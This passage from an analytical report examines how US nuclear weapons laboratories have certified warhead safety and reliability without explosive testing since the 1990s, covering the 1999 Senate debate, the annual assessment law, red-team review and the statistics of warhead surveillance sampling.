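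The Los Alamos Study Group came closest to arguing that the program bought the laboratories' consent. Before the August decision, it wrote that JASON's earlier review had treated "compensation" to the laboratories for the loss of testing as the "basic principle" of the plan. "Compensation" is ambiguous, since new experiments can compensate for lost data as well as for lost status and income. The group also objected that JASON's chairman, Sidney Drell, had close ties to the Energy Department. Drell also chaired the 1995 study. His ties are a reason to be cautious about JASON's support for the program, but a weaker reason to discount its technical doubts about very small tests.

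Robinson's account is better evidence of an exchange than anything the critics wrote. White House officials asked the directors for their terms and then met those terms. But the term Robinson valued most was the right to test in an emergency, which brought the laboratories no money. The record indicates that the directors traded their support for conditions they thought they needed. It does not show that funding changed anyone's technical judgment, or whether the directors would have opposed the treaty if offered less.

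### Pressure on the directors

The directors and their colleagues openly described one kind of pressure from the administration, which decided what question they could answer. Schlesinger told the Senate in 1997 that the administration had asked the laboratories how best to sustain confidence in the warheads once tests were over. Nobody had asked them how to maximise confidence, he said, because the obvious answer was to keep testing. Robinson confirmed this in 1999. He said that the directors' description of stewardship as the best way to maintain warheads without tests was "in some sense a tautology", since "we were instructed only to consider the case of no testing". Barker, who served on a panel of former defence officials, said Reis gave the panel the same ground rule.

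Hecker did not present this as improper. He wrote that the laboratories support national policy decisions and do not make them, and that it would be irresponsible to neglect stewardship in the hope that tests would return. Robinson began his testimony by noting that, by tradition, nobody vets a director's statement in advance. None of this was an order to find a particular warhead safe or reliable. Any claim that the administration influenced the yearly findings themselves would have to be inferred from the laboratories' dependence on its money.

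In 1997 Senator Jon Kyl asked both design laboratories whether confidence in the warheads would decline without tests, and their directors gave different answers. Hecker replied that it had already "decreased somewhat", which he considered inevitable but so far manageable. Tarter wrote that he still had confidence in the warheads and expected to keep it if stewardship went to plan. Reis, the official responsible for the program, told the Senate that he had as much confidence as in 1993 or "perhaps even more". All three still supported certification that year, so a certificate could hide disagreement about whether confidence was rising or falling.

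Officials may have been more doubtful in private. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the 1997 hearing, reported that nearly all the senior laboratory and Energy Department officials who spoke to his staff would have preferred to delay joining the treaty until stewardship was more mature. One said, "We do not know if stockpile stewardship is good enough", which is blunter than anything the directors signed. Cochran did not name these officials and was himself sceptical of the treaty, so the quotations are hard to assess.

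### The hearing and the vote

On 7 October 1999, less than a week before the Senate voted, the Senate Committee on Armed Services (1999) heard from all three directors on whether stewardship could adequately verify the safety and reliability of the warheads under a test ban.

Browne was confident in the current stockpile and believed that a fully supported program could maintain it without tests. But he listed several trends that were "reducing my confidence level each year", including budget shortfalls, extra work and a growing number of faults to resolve. Los Alamos had already dealt with several problems that, in the past, it would most likely have settled with explosive tests. Browne did not expect the main tools of stewardship to be complete until the middle of the next decade. Even then, scientists would have to extrapolate a long way from laboratory experiments to the conditions inside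 an exploding warhead.

Tarter gave stewardship an "excellent chance" of success, but warned that it was "not a sure thing". He called it "a race against time" because the new tools had to be ready within about a decade, while scientists who had taken part in explosive tests were still there to check them and train their successors. The warheads had also needed more work than Livermore had expected. Livermore had just begun to return refurbished W87 missile warheads to the stockpile after a structural change. Tarter had said in 1997 that the laboratory would have tested this change if it could.

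Robinson was the most doubtful. In four years of certification Sandia had found no problem that required a test, and he thought stewardship might well succeed for designs already tested. But he could not guarantee that it would, or even that anyone could prove it had. He said that to give up tests was "to live with uncertainty". He expected confidence to decline eventually, mostly because experienced people would leave, though nobody could predict how fast. He thought the hardest period would come two to four administrations later, and he did not trust politicians to keep their promises until then. After a 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, the budget for staying ready to resume them had fallen by about half each year.

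These statements differ in tone more than in substance. All three directors considered the warheads sound in 1999, made their support conditional on the safeguards, and thought the main challenges for stewardship lay ahead. Ellis, reporting for the State Department, wrote that all three believed it would take another five to ten years to judge the program.

Each side cited the parts of this testimony that supported its position. Richardson (1999), in *Testimony For U.S. Energy Secretary Bill Richardson*, told the committee that certification was "working now" and warned that rejecting the treaty would signal "open season" to countries that wanted nuclear weapons. Robinson objected to how some in the administration had described the directors' position, and said that any claim of their absolute support was "incomplete and misleading" if it left out the safeguards.

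Opponents focused on what the directors could not promise. The committee's chairman, John Warner, compared stewardship to replacing the parts of a car without turning the ignition. In a *Senate Floor Speech*, Kay Bailey Hutchison called the new tools "still unbuilt and unproven", which was true of several of the largest. Foster (1999), in *Statement of John S. Foster, Jr*, opposed ratification on purely technical grounds, and his opinion carried some weight because he was a former director of Livermore.

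Senators had begun quoting selectively well before this hearing. In 1997 Cochran quoted Hecker's view that nothing can replace a full test of a complex system. In his letter to Kyl, Hecker followed almost the same passage with a warning, which Cochran left out, that relying on an occasional test instead of a robust stewardship program would damage long-term confidence. Cochran's colleague Carl Levin, who supported the treaty, told the same hearing that the top experts were confident stewardship would work, although Hecker had written that he could not guarantee it indefinitely.

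The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, leaving it 19 short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Only four Republicans voted in favour, according to International Information Programs, a State Department news service. Because the vote was so partisan, the directors' testimony probably changed few votes. The rejection did not mean that the warheads needed tests. Warner himself said that there was "no technical urgency" to resume testing, and opponents of the treaty said they still supported the moratorium.

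The United States therefore kept the program it had designed to make the treaty acceptable, but without the treaty. Safeguard F lost its formal purpose because there was no binding ban to withdraw from. The directors kept writing their yearly letters, which Congress later required by law. In *Statement of Ambassador C. Paul Robinson*, Robinson (2008) told a House committee that parts of stewardship had worked better than he expected, but that he could not yet prove it could replace explosive tests and believed no one else could either.

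## The annual assessment law and how the letters are produced

From 1995 to 2002, the directors wrote their yearly letters under an instruction from President Clinton, which President George W. Bush renewed in 2001. Congress made the instruction law in December 2002. A panel appointed by Congress had spent the previous three years observing the directors and their reviewers at work, and Congress addressed several of the panel's complaints with requirements in the law.

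### The Foster panel

Congress asked the panel whether the yearly certification, as people then called it, could sustain confidence in the warheads. The panel was unlikely to judge a substitute for testing leniently. Its chairman, John Foster, had opposed ratification of the test ban treaty, and one of the other four members, James Schlesinger, had protested when Clinton gave up the last permitted tests. George Miller, of Livermore's 1987 report, was among the advisers.

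In *FY 1999 Report*, Agnew, Foster and colleagues (1999) found no reason to question the certifications made up to then, but noted that the laboratories had already changed some stockpiled weapons in ways they would have checked with an explosive test if they could have.

The panel worried more about incentives. If people thought the goal was simply to certify, the process might become a "looking-good" exercise in which they avoided hard questions and played down risks. Agnew and colleagues wanted people to understand that a certification was successful if it was accurate, even if it was unfavourable, and that nobody would be punished for an answer that politicians disliked.

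The executive branch had classified the certification documents at a level that suited their conclusion that no test was needed. The opposite conclusion would have required a higher classification. The panel feared that this unintended incentive might discourage bad news, and advised the government to classify all future reviews and letters. Mason (2021), in *The state of the nuclear stockpile*, recalls that several of the early letters were unclassified and only a few pages long. After letters like those, outsiders would have taken a sudden switch to secrecy as a sign that something was wrong.

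The panel also found less checking than the number of signatures suggested. The Energy Secretary, the Nuclear Weapons Council and STRATCOM all reviewed the findings but relied on the same detailed work. Nobody above the Project Officers Groups examined that work closely. These groups are the joint military and Energy Department teams that look after each warhead type, and some had much less experience than others. The panel told the Air Force in particular to strengthen its groups.

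Agnew, Foster and colleagues (2001) warned in their second report, *FY 2000 Report to Congress*, that the official reliability figures, which leave out any doubt about the nuclear parts, could give an unwary reader "misplaced confidence".

The Foster panel's final report (2002) was the harshest. The panel judged the process adequate in the short run, because the warheads had been tested explosively before the moratorium, but inadequate in the long run, because those tests would one day cease to be relevant and nobody knew when. It described a complacent culture in which people too often found reasons why they should not or could not look into a possible way for a warhead to fail when someone raised one.

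The panel also objected that the President asked the directors only whether a technical problem required an immediate return to testing. A director could truthfully answer no and still have serious worries about the next ten years.

Congress passed its law nine months later. GAO lists what the law added to the earlier process, and Shalles (2020), in *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process*, a Los Alamos guide, traces later amendments. Set against the panel's proposals, the result looks like this:

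| What the panel proposed | What followed |
|---|---|
| A red team in each laboratory to look for possible failures | Compulsory since 2002, with members from the other two laboratories |
| Review of each warhead by the rival design laboratory | Authorised in the act for fiscal year 2010, but optional |
| Reports on scientific tools, factories and readiness to test | Compulsory since 2002 |
| An assessment of every warhead type by every director | Not adopted: directors assess only the types they are responsible for |
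| A comparison of each warhead with the alternatives | Left to the STRATCOM commander, in case an assessment finds a deficiency |
| Classified letters, whatever their conclusion | Now compulsory |

### What the law requires

For most of its history, the provision was section 2525 of title 50. The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress regarding the condition* is the official text of that version. In December 2025, the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) moved the stockpile provisions to title 10, where this one became section 6117. PolicyRisk's *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress Regarding the Condition*, on a legal website, has the current wording.

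The heads of the three laboratories and the commander of STRATCOM must each make an assessment. Each covers a warhead type only "to the extent" that he or she is directly responsible for its safety, reliability, performance or military effectiveness. In practice, the director of one design laboratory, the director of Sandia and the commander assess each type.

The laboratory that assesses a weapon need not be the one that designed it. Los Alamos National Laboratory designed five of the seven weapon systems it counts in the stockpile, but it assesses only four. In 2005 Livermore took over the fifth, the W80, a cruise missile warhead whose early version had failed its cold test.

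By 1 December each official must send a report to his or her own department's secretary and to the Nuclear Weapons Council. On explosive tests, the report must cover three points:

- Whether any underground test is necessary to resolve a problem found in the assessments. If so, the official must name the test and explain why nothing else would resolve the problem.
- Which tests might have value even though they are not necessary, and what that value would be.
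- Whether the country is ready to carry out any of the tests named, if the President orders them.

The second point lets a director take a position between "all is well" and "we must test". GAO found that directors have used it to list high-priority tests that would yield significant data on known problems, and that the list went to the officials who keep the Nevada site ready. Directors can therefore report no need for a test and still think they would learn something from one.

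The law does not define "necessary", so each director must still judge where the tripwire that John Browne asked about in 1999 lies. A director who calls for a test must show why every other option falls short, but one who sees no need for a test does not have to show that the other options are good enough, beyond a "concise statement" on whether the laboratory's scientific tools are adequate.

The laboratory directors must also comment on the factories' ability to find and fix problems, summarise what their reviewers found, and list any significant finding investigations, which are formal inquiries into defects that may affect safety or reliability. All four officials must disclose anything that hampers their ability to judge accurately.

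The Secretaries of Defense and Energy then have until 1 February to send every report to the President "without change". They may add comments and must add their own conclusions. That deadline was a month later until Congress moved it in the act for fiscal year 2013, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Council*. The President must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If the President does not, the four officials must brief the congressional defence committees by 30 March.

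These rules gave Paul Robinson most of what he had asked senators for in 1999, a legal guarantee that Congress would see dissent. Neither a secretary nor a President can lawfully withhold or rewrite a director's letter. But the guarantee covers only the four officials' letters. A red team reports to its director, and the President learns the team's views from the director's summary.

### One cycle, step by step

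GAO gives the fullest public account of how the letters are produced, covering the 2005 and 2006 cycles. Each cycle took about 14 months, so one began before the previous one had ended. In the 2005 cycle, laboratory staff started their technical analysis in December 2004 and finished in July 2005. The directors and the commander completed their reports by mid-October, and the Nuclear Weapons Council finished the package for the President at the end of February 2006.

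The participants wrote seven kinds of report during the process. The dates below come from Shalles and describe it as it worked at Los Alamos and STRATCOM in 2020, when its basic outline had changed little.

| Report | Who writes it | When (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment report on each warhead type | Staff of the design laboratory and Sandia | Late July |
| Red team report | Experts from the three laboratories | August |
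| Director's letter | The laboratory director | By 30 September |
| Advisory team's report to STRATCOM | Mostly retired weapons experts | After a meeting in June |
| Commander's letter | The STRATCOM commander | By 1 December |
| Project Officers Group report on each type | The joint group for that warhead | No date given |
| Report on Stockpile Assessments | The Nuclear Weapons Council, for the two secretaries | By 1 February |

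The cycle begins in January, when NNSA sends each director a schedule and a letter setting out what the technical reports must contain. The managers responsible for each Los Alamos warhead draft its report with their counterparts at Sandia. Other managers at Los Alamos comment on the first version in March. NNSA, the other laboratories and the Project Officers Groups receive a second version in late April, and the deputy directors read a third in July.

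According to Shalles, these reports contain no original information, and nobody runs calculations or experiments specially for them. They summarise the results of the year's inspections, simulations and experiments, including how far each warhead's margins exceed the uncertainty about them. The lack of new work is less of a concern because the stewardship program produces evidence all year. But the yearly assessment will rarely find a problem that the program was not already looking for, so much depends on the people whose job is to challenge it.

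More than 1,000 people at Los Alamos National Laboratory contribute to the roughly 100-page assessment behind the letter, according to the laboratory. The director hears from the warhead managers, the red team and Livermore's reviewers during the summer, then writes the letter. Wallace noted that nobody can change the letter's specifics after it leaves the laboratory. Sandia keeps a similar timetable. *Yearlong evaluation process verifies weapons' reliability* (Sandia National Laboratories, 2023) reports that Sandia's director, James Peery, signed that year's letter in September.

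STRATCOM runs its own review in parallel. Each June its advisers meet for about a week with the laboratories, the military services and NNSA. In 2006 officials told GAO that this was the only time each year that everyone involved met to discuss each weapon at a technical level. The advisers then tell the commander how confident they are in each weapon type, whether it warrants a return to testing, and where they disagree with the laboratories.

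The commander's own report stated whether confidence in the reliability of each type had risen, fallen or stayed the same. The directors and Victor Reis had given senators very different answers to that question in 1997.

In the last stage, the Nuclear Weapons Council adds an executive summary and a joint letter from the secretaries of defense and energy. When GAO reviewed the process, the summary took more than five months to prepare, and officials at NNSA and the laboratories doubted it was worth the effort. But congressional staff and a former National Security Council official who read it found it useful for comparing one year with the next.

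The summary for the 2005 cycle highlighted two disagreements. The directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over whether their scientific tools were adequate, and the laboratory directors differed from the commander over the long-term need for tests. GAO did not report who took which side, but the disagreements are evidence that the signatories do not simply copy each other's conclusions.

The summary is not an outside check on the laboratories, because NNSA helps draft it and the Department of Defense lists laboratory and factory personnel among the council's staff. The letters are attached unaltered so that the President can see any problems the summary plays down.

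### Red teams and rival laboratories

The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *National Security Laboratories' Annual Reporting of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Assessment* (2004) examined the 2003 cycle, the first under the new law, and found nothing that undermined the validity of the letters. The auditors reviewed documents and inspection data and interviewed staff, but they did not try to judge whether the scientific tools were appropriate. Their conclusion is therefore more about the reporting process than the condition of the warheads.

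The letters had gaps. Livermore's did not directly say whether its tools were adequate. Livermore and Los Alamos both considered the overall adequacy of the factories' tools to be outside their scope, although the law covered it. The letters from Los Alamos and Sandia left out the required summary of their red teams' findings, so readers, including the President, could not learn from those letters what the red teams had found.

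The auditors also found that Livermore's red team charter prohibited original technical work, such as calculations or experiments. NNSA made Livermore remove the restriction for 2004 and instructed all three directors to answer every question in the law.

NNSA also rejected the auditors' proposal that its own coordinator read the red team reports. It argued that the teams belonged to the directors and that sharing their reports might affect the independence of the process. This argument has some merit, since critics may write more freely if the agency that funds their laboratory will not read their reports. But if the director controls who sees the report, outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone dealt with the criticisms. The auditors had interviewed red team members and did not think the coordinator's review would interfere with their independence. On balance, the auditors' argument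 seems stronger.

Two years later GAO found that red team members could interview any employee without telling management in advance. Some members were retired, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own and no resources to run experiments or gather data, so although Livermore's team had gained permission to do original work, it couldn't afford to do much. Without those resources, a red team can find a weak argument in a report but can't produce the measurement that would show the report to be wrong.

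Dual validation was meant to fill this gap. The 2010 amendment lets NNSA set up teams from the design laboratory that is not in charge of a warhead. It requires that they have access to all inspection and underground test data for every warhead type in the stockpile, and that they do their own calculations and pursue their own experiments. By 2020 officials called them Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Teams, and four teams from Livermore were assessing the four Los Alamos weapons.

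Review by a rival laboratory is the strongest of the internal checks, because its scientists have the skill to find a mistake and some professional interest in doing so. But the law uses the word "may", so a future NNSA administrator could disband the teams without asking Congress. The timing is also odd, because according to Shalles, the Livermore teams brief the Los Alamos director in August but deliver their written reports in December, more than two months after the director has to sign.

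The panel pointed out in 1999 that Sandia had no sister laboratory to check its work, and the law provides dual validation only for the laboratories that design the nuclear part of the warhead. This gap matters less than it would at the nuclear design laboratories, because engineers can test Sandia's components directly. Sandia also says that the information in its letter goes through internal and external peer review. But the panel was also concerned about how the parts work together, which is harder to check by testing components one at a time.

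All of these reviewers come from a small pool of people. In 1999 Agnew and colleagues estimated that perhaps 150 American designers had experience of explosive tests, most of them retired, and that about 50 would be left by 2020. The members of STRATCOM's advisory team had generally retired from the laboratories or the armed forces, or had held posts at major defence contractors. The panel praised them for asking tough questions, but wanted a few younger experts from fields such as forensics and materials science to challenge accepted practice.

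The commander therefore has independent authority but relies largely on technical briefings from the people under review. The commander does not work for NNSA or a laboratory, and has good reason to want to know about weapons that might fail, having to plan on using them.

### Money, careers and the directors' advice

The laboratories that assess the warheads would also do much of the work resulting from any problem they found. A doubt about a warhead can support a request for a new machine or a refurbishment. In the assessment cycles that GAO studied, NNSA tried to guard against this by telling the laboratories that their technical reports should not become "advocacy platforms" for particular upgrades, facilities or technologies.

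The rule applied only to the technical reports. NNSA let the directors decide the format and organisation of their own reports, beyond what the law required. Livermore's 2003 letter shows how advocacy can enter those reports. The law required directors to address whether the current tools were adequate, but the letter discussed progress on future ones, including the laboratory's giant laser. Advocacy is hard to separate from assessment because the law obliges directors to comment on tools and factories, and a frank statement that a factory is inadequate reads much like a request for a new one.

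The letters can also be too optimistic. Mason, the director of Los Alamos, wrote that they often report on refurbishments because these are "timely examples of success and advancement". That is understandable in a letter to the President, but it is close to the "looking-good" exercise that the Foster panel feared. The National Nuclear Security Administration's own targets do little to help. Its *Nuclear Stockpile Annual Assessment* (2021) sets out the goal of completing the assessment by 15 March each year, which rewards punctuality but doesn't measure whether the assessment was right.

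Financial interest did not always favor raising more alarm or resuming tests. In 2002 the Foster panel found people at the laboratories and NNSA reluctant to spend money on shortening the two to three years needed to prepare an explosive test. Many of them thought that tests would never resume and that the money would come out of their other programs. The laboratory directors must tell the President how ready the country is to test, and their laboratories have a financial stake in how much the government spends on that readiness.

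Another law, section 6126 of title 10, in PolicyRisk's *Advice to President and Congress Regarding Safety, Security, and Reliability*, addresses political pressure. No individual may "take any action against, or otherwise constrain" a laboratory director for presenting professional views on the stockpile to the President, the National Security Council or Congress. The ban explicitly covers the President's representatives, including officials of the White House budget office. It also protects the heads of the weapons factories and the members of the Nuclear Weapons Council. Congress added its opinion that such advice should be "scientifically based, without regard for politics".

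The protection forbids a wide range of actions, but it covers a narrow group and does not mention the warhead managers and red team members who give the directors most of their information. The section sets no penalty. It also does not affect the government's budget process when a director has commented on facilities and infrastructure, so officials can still refuse the money a director says the laboratory needs.

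A director's job is also less secure than a judge's or a tenured professor's. Private contractors run the laboratories for NNSA, and at Los Alamos the contractor is Triad National Security. NNSA pays for the work, comments on drafts of the technical reports, and oversees the contract of the company that employs the director. Anyone who wanted to remove an awkward director could give some other reason, and the director would have trouble proving the real one.

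Neither GAO nor the Inspector General reported a case of a director softening a finding under such pressure. This is only mildly reassuring, because neither was looking for such cases. GAO was describing the process, and the Inspector General was checking whether the letters met the law's reporting requirements.

### Secret letters and urgent tests

The law requires the package for the President and Congress to be "in classified form only". An older provision, the U.S. Code's *Form of certifications regarding the safety or reliability of the nuclear weapons*, set the same rule for certifications by the two secretaries. The Foster panel had identified a penalty on reporting bad news. The rule removed it, because a worrying letter no longer stands out by being secret.

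The public sees only what officials choose to say about the letters. The coordinator of the Los Alamos assessment, for example, told Los Alamos National Laboratory that the letter assures the President "and the world" that the stockpile remains safe, secure and effective. An official could say that even if the letter were full of reservations, and independent scientists without clearances would have no way to check, as auditors and congressional staff with clearances can. In 1997 anyone could read in a Senate document that Siegfried Hecker's confidence had "decreased somewhat". If a director wrote the same thing in a letter today, only a few cleared readers would see it.

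Officials told GAO that if a warhead developed a problem that urgently needed an explosive test, they would notify the secretaries, the President and Congress immediately, without waiting for the annual letters, which are produced on a 14-month cycle. The Department of Defense described the same arrangement in 2020.

The laboratories would first look hard for another solution. They could replace a component, refurbish the warhead, retire some of the weapons, or ask the military for an exception to its requirements. Unlike the other options, an exception would relax the requirements and leave the warhead unchanged.

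If none of that worked, the request for a test would reach the President outside section 6117. That section sets deadlines, requires a red team and guarantees unaltered delivery for the yearly reports, but it sets no procedure for an urgent request. One Defense Department official told GAO that a test would take 18 months or more to prepare. That is longer than a full cycle, so the yearly reports would eventually reflect the President's decision, but only after the President had made it. Section 6126, which applies at any time of year, would still protect the director who raised the concern.

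## Inspecting a sample of warheads each year

The directors base their letters on evidence that other people gather during the year. They learn about the condition of the warheads largely through surveillance, in which crews remove a few warheads of each type from service, take them apart and test them without a nuclear explosion.

In the Sandia report *Surveillance of the future stockpile*, Mueller gave the program two aims: to find problems so that someone can fix them, and to "assure that when we do not find problems, none exist". Surveillance has a long record of achieving the first aim. No sample can fully achieve the second, and how close a sample comes depends on how many warheads crews inspect and what kind of defect they are looking for.

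### From the stockpile to the test bench

In the early 2000s, officials picked 11 warheads a year at random from each of the nine types then in the stockpile, about 100 in all, according to Sandia Lab News' *Stockpile surveillance program overview*. Technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas took them apart, following procedures written by Sandia's engineers. Coggeshall (2021) explained in *Weapons surveillance* that crews start with methods that leave the parts usable, such as visual inspection and imaging, then choose a few weapons for tests that destroy them.

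About eight of the 11 went to a Sandia laboratory at Pantex for more than 400 tests. Engineers tested the non-nuclear systems as a whole, then the alternative fuzing options and some individual components. They ran some tests at the hottest and coldest temperatures in the specification. The laboratory also uses centrifuges to simulate launch and re-entry (Schneidmiller, 2017).

At least three more warheads of each type went through flight tests. Crews replaced the nuclear package with instruments that radioed back data, and the military dropped the weapon from an aircraft or launched it on a missile. Little survives a missile flight, so engineers have to work out the cause of any failure from the radio data and what observers saw. GAO reported in a 1996 review of surveillance that the Energy Department also flew some warheads without the radio equipment because they behaved more like real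 ones, but engineers learned little from those flights about how the components had worked.

None of these tests operates the nuclear parts, so technicians check those parts by destructively examining components from one warhead of each type a year. GAO said they should ideally examine one pit, one secondary, one set of high explosive, one or two boost gas systems, and two to five sets of detonators.

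### Opening and closing an investigation

If a Sandia component gives an odd result, a system evaluation engineer decides whether the problem could affect the weapon's safety or reliability. If it could, the engineer opens and chairs a significant finding investigation. The team looks for the cause, estimates the effect on the rest of the stockpile and recommends what to do. Sandia's design groups then decide whether to make repairs. If the finding lowers the reliability of a warhead type, the Energy Department tells the Defense Department.

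According to Zerriffi and Makhijani, the Energy Department considered three responses to a fault in the 1990s: leaving it alone if it was minor, remaking the part to its original specification, or certifying a remade or redesigned part. They objected that the department had left out a fourth option, retiring the warhead from the stockpile. Officials included retirement when they described the process to GAO in 2006.

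Investigations have often started late. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit on Stockpile Surveillance Testing* (2006) summarises a 2001 audit, which found that officials sometimes took more than 300 working days to confirm that they needed an investigation, although their own limit was 45. Most of the investigations that the auditors examined had been open for more than a year, the department's benchmark for finishing one. Since 300 working days is longer than a calendar year, a suspected defect could miss an entire annual assessment before the investigation formally began.

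Old designs make the work harder. Sandia Lab News reported that many early designers had kept their reasoning in personal notebooks and then retired, and that some old radars still used vacuum tubes for which no spares existed.

### What 22 warheads can show

Suppose a fraction *p* of the warheads of one type have the same defect. A randomly chosen warhead is free of it with probability 1 − *p*, and all the warheads in a random sample of *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one defective warhead is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 11 warheads a year, two years of inspections give a sample of 22. If 10 percent of the warheads have the defect, the chance of finding it is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90 percent.

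| Share of warheads with the defect | One year (11 inspected) | Two years (22) | Four years (44) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| 5% | 43% | 68% | 90% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2% | 4% |

The 10 percent row shows the official goal. A Los Alamos engineer told Coggeshall in 2021 that the program could find a defect that affects 10 percent of warheads with 90 percent probability within two years. To have the same chance of finding a defect that affects 1 percent, crews would have to inspect about 230 warheads, which would take 21 years.

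This formula assumes the stockpile is much larger than the sample. Sandia engineers worked through a smaller case in *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items* (2012). If inspectors check 25 items out of 500 and find no defects, they can be 93 percent confident that no more than 10 percent are defective, but only 23 percent confident that no more than 1 percent are. To be certain that none is defective, they would have to check all 500.

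Sample sizes have varied. In 1996, GAO reported a plan to sample 40 to 44 warheads of each type over four years. *Assessing the Stockpile*, a later Los Alamos National Laboratory web page, gives about ten a year. For fiscal years 2013 to 2015, Schneidmiller reported a target of 107 laboratory tests across eight types, an average of four to five per type each year, or roughly half the earlier number. If crews also flew two or three of each type a year, they would have needed about three years to reach 22.

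*The Transition of the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile Towards Nuclear-Zero* (Fernandez, 2011), a set of Sandia slides, also gives a three-year period and describes the goal as "90-10-3". The two-year figure from 2021 is hard to reconcile with this unless sample sizes had risen again by then.

The sample is much smaller for defects that imaging cannot detect. If technicians cut open one pit of each type a year, they have only a 19 percent chance of finding such a defect within two years when it affects a tenth of the pits. They would need 22 years to reach 90 percent. GAO found that technicians chose components for these tests by judgment, not at random, so they might do better by picking suspicious parts.

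Flight tests have a similar limit. Officials told GAO that three flights a year gave a 90 percent chance of finding a defect that appears only in flight if it affected 18 percent of warheads. This matches the formula for 12 flights over four years. In 1992 they cut the plan for Air Force missile warheads to two flights a year. They said the share of warheads that would have to be defective for the same chance of detection rose to 22 percent, although the formula gives 25 percent.

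### Why no sample can show one in a million

The military can plan around a few duds, but a single accidental nuclear explosion would be a catastrophe. The safety limits are therefore so strict that no inspection program can confirm that warheads meet them.

A laboratory that runs *n* trials without a failure can rule out a failure probability of *p* at 95 percent confidence only if (1 − *p*)ⁿ is below 0.05. When *p* is small, this takes about 3/*p* trials, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Ruling out a failure probability of one in a million therefore takes the three million trials mentioned earlier.

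Crews had inspected about 14,000 weapons by 1996. Even if every inspection had tested the same safety feature and it had worked each time, the results would show only that the feature fails less than once in about 4,700 trials. The 88 explosive tests that the Energy Department classes as safety experiments would support only a weaker limit. If all of them had used the same design and succeeded, they would show that its failure rate was below about one in 30.

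The standard for one-point safety, which limits the nuclear yield if the explosive detonates at a single spot, therefore depended on analysis even when the laboratories could test. Designers learn much more from a detonation started at the most dangerous spot than from one started at a random spot, but they have to know which spot is the most dangerous, and early checks on the B28's type of primary had not found it.

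### What inspectors have found

According to GAO, surveillance produced about 2,400 findings from 1958 to 1996. More than half were "significant", meaning they revealed a defect or failure. Only 370 were "actionable", meaning they lowered a weapon's reliability or led officials to act, and 118 of those led to retrofits or major design changes. About 1.3 percent of the tests identified a failure that would have stopped the weapon from working as intended.

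Many findings were repeats. Zerriffi and Makhijani put the number of distinct defects at about 800, of which about 400 were actionable. Surveillance had found three-quarters of the problems in the Energy Department's database. The rest were found through research, underground tests and other means, so a clean inspection record does not rule out a fault. In the laboratories' study of this history, Johnson and colleagues reported problems in both nuclear and non-nuclear components and expected more as the warheads aged past their original design expectations.

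Zerriffi and Makhijani analysed 245 actionable types of defect that affected safety, reliability or operation. Seven of them appear in both columns here:

| Part of the warhead | Safety problems | Reliability problems |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | 38 | 27 |
| Secondary | 2 | 8 |
| Non-nuclear parts | 26 | 151 |

Non-nuclear parts account for about 80 percent of the reliability problems, partly because a warhead has far more of them. Another reason is that engineers can switch them on to see whether they work, whereas they can only examine a pit or a secondary. The small number of problems found in nuclear parts is therefore weaker evidence that those parts are reliable than it seems.

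About 70 percent of the actionable defects led to no change in the warhead itself. Officials instead changed the production process or test equipment, accepted a lower reliability, or rewrote the specification to match the defect.

### Bad copies, ageing parts and flawed designs

The sampling formula assumes that a test always exposes the defect in a warhead that has it. If the test exposes it only with probability *d*, the chance of finding the defect falls to 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. With 22 warheads sampled, a defect in 10 percent of the stockpile and a test that works half the time, the chance drops from 90 percent to 68 percent. The formula helps show why manufacturing defects, ageing and design flaws are difficult to find for different reasons.

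A manufacturing defect typically affects only some of the warheads, so *p* may be small. Sandia's engineers stress in *Defect Types and Surveillance Strategies for One-Shot Items* that careful measurements of good units do not reveal how many bad ones exist. Inspectors have to test enough units to find a bad one. Fernandez adds that computer simulations rarely uncover such defects, because nobody knows to include them in the model. The chance of finding a defect present from the start grows over the years, because it can turn up in any year's sample and inspectors can combine the results.

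Because warheads age, the engineers advise counting only recent tests. A warhead that passed ten years ago provides little evidence about corrosion that began last year. If 5 percent of the warheads of one type have developed a fault since the last inspection, inspecting the next 11 gives a 43 percent chance of finding it.

Inspectors can do much better if a part deteriorates gradually and they measure the right property. If the part has a very large margin, five samples may be enough to show with 90 percent confidence that fewer than 2 percent of units fall short of the requirement. But some parts fail without warning. For example, tiny voids can grow inside an electrical connection that carries current normally until it breaks. The engineers report that ageing usually shows up as sudden failures like this one rather than as a measured decline.

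Ageing caused only eight of the 66 safety problems in Zerriffi and Makhijani's analysis, and none of the eight was in a nuclear part. Inspectors found seven of them within five years of the type's first production, and the other, in a B61 radar, after 18 years. The department counted those years from the first warhead of each type, so they don't show how old the warhead with the problem was. The records seem to suggest that ageing matters little for safety, but they end in the mid-1990s, when the stockpile was much younger than it is now.

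Unlike a manufacturing defect, a design flaw is usually present in every warhead of the type, so *p* is 1 and one warhead is a large enough sample, but *d* can be low. Laboratory and flight tests can expose a badly designed fuze or parachute, and routine inspection caught the W47's corroding safety device because inspectors could try to operate it. But inspectors could have taken apart every faulty W52 and found each one built exactly as designed.

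### Missed inspections

These calculations hold only if crews carry out the planned tests, and they have often fallen behind. Between 1992 and 1995, they flew three of a planned 12 W88 warheads and completed 15 of about 28 laboratory tests, because Pantex lacked an approved safety study for taking the W88 apart. For three flights to have a 90 percent chance of revealing a defect that appears only in flight, more than half of the warheads must have it. Officials told GAO that they were not worried, because they had tested many new W88s that had never entered the stockpile. Those tests were reasonable evidence of how well the factory had built a fairly new warhead, but not of how storage and handling had affected warheads in the stockpile.

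Tests of pits fell as much as four to five years behind schedule after the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado stopped work in 1989. Officials believed they could generally suspend tests of such long-lived parts for three years before the loss of confidence became a concern. The delay in pit tests exceeded that limit, but officials told GAO that their confidence had not fallen to a worrying level. By then the tests had nearly caught up.

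GAO also reported that missed tests do not lower the official reliability figures, because only a test finding can. Officials agreed that the backlogs had reduced their confidence in the figures but could not say by how much.

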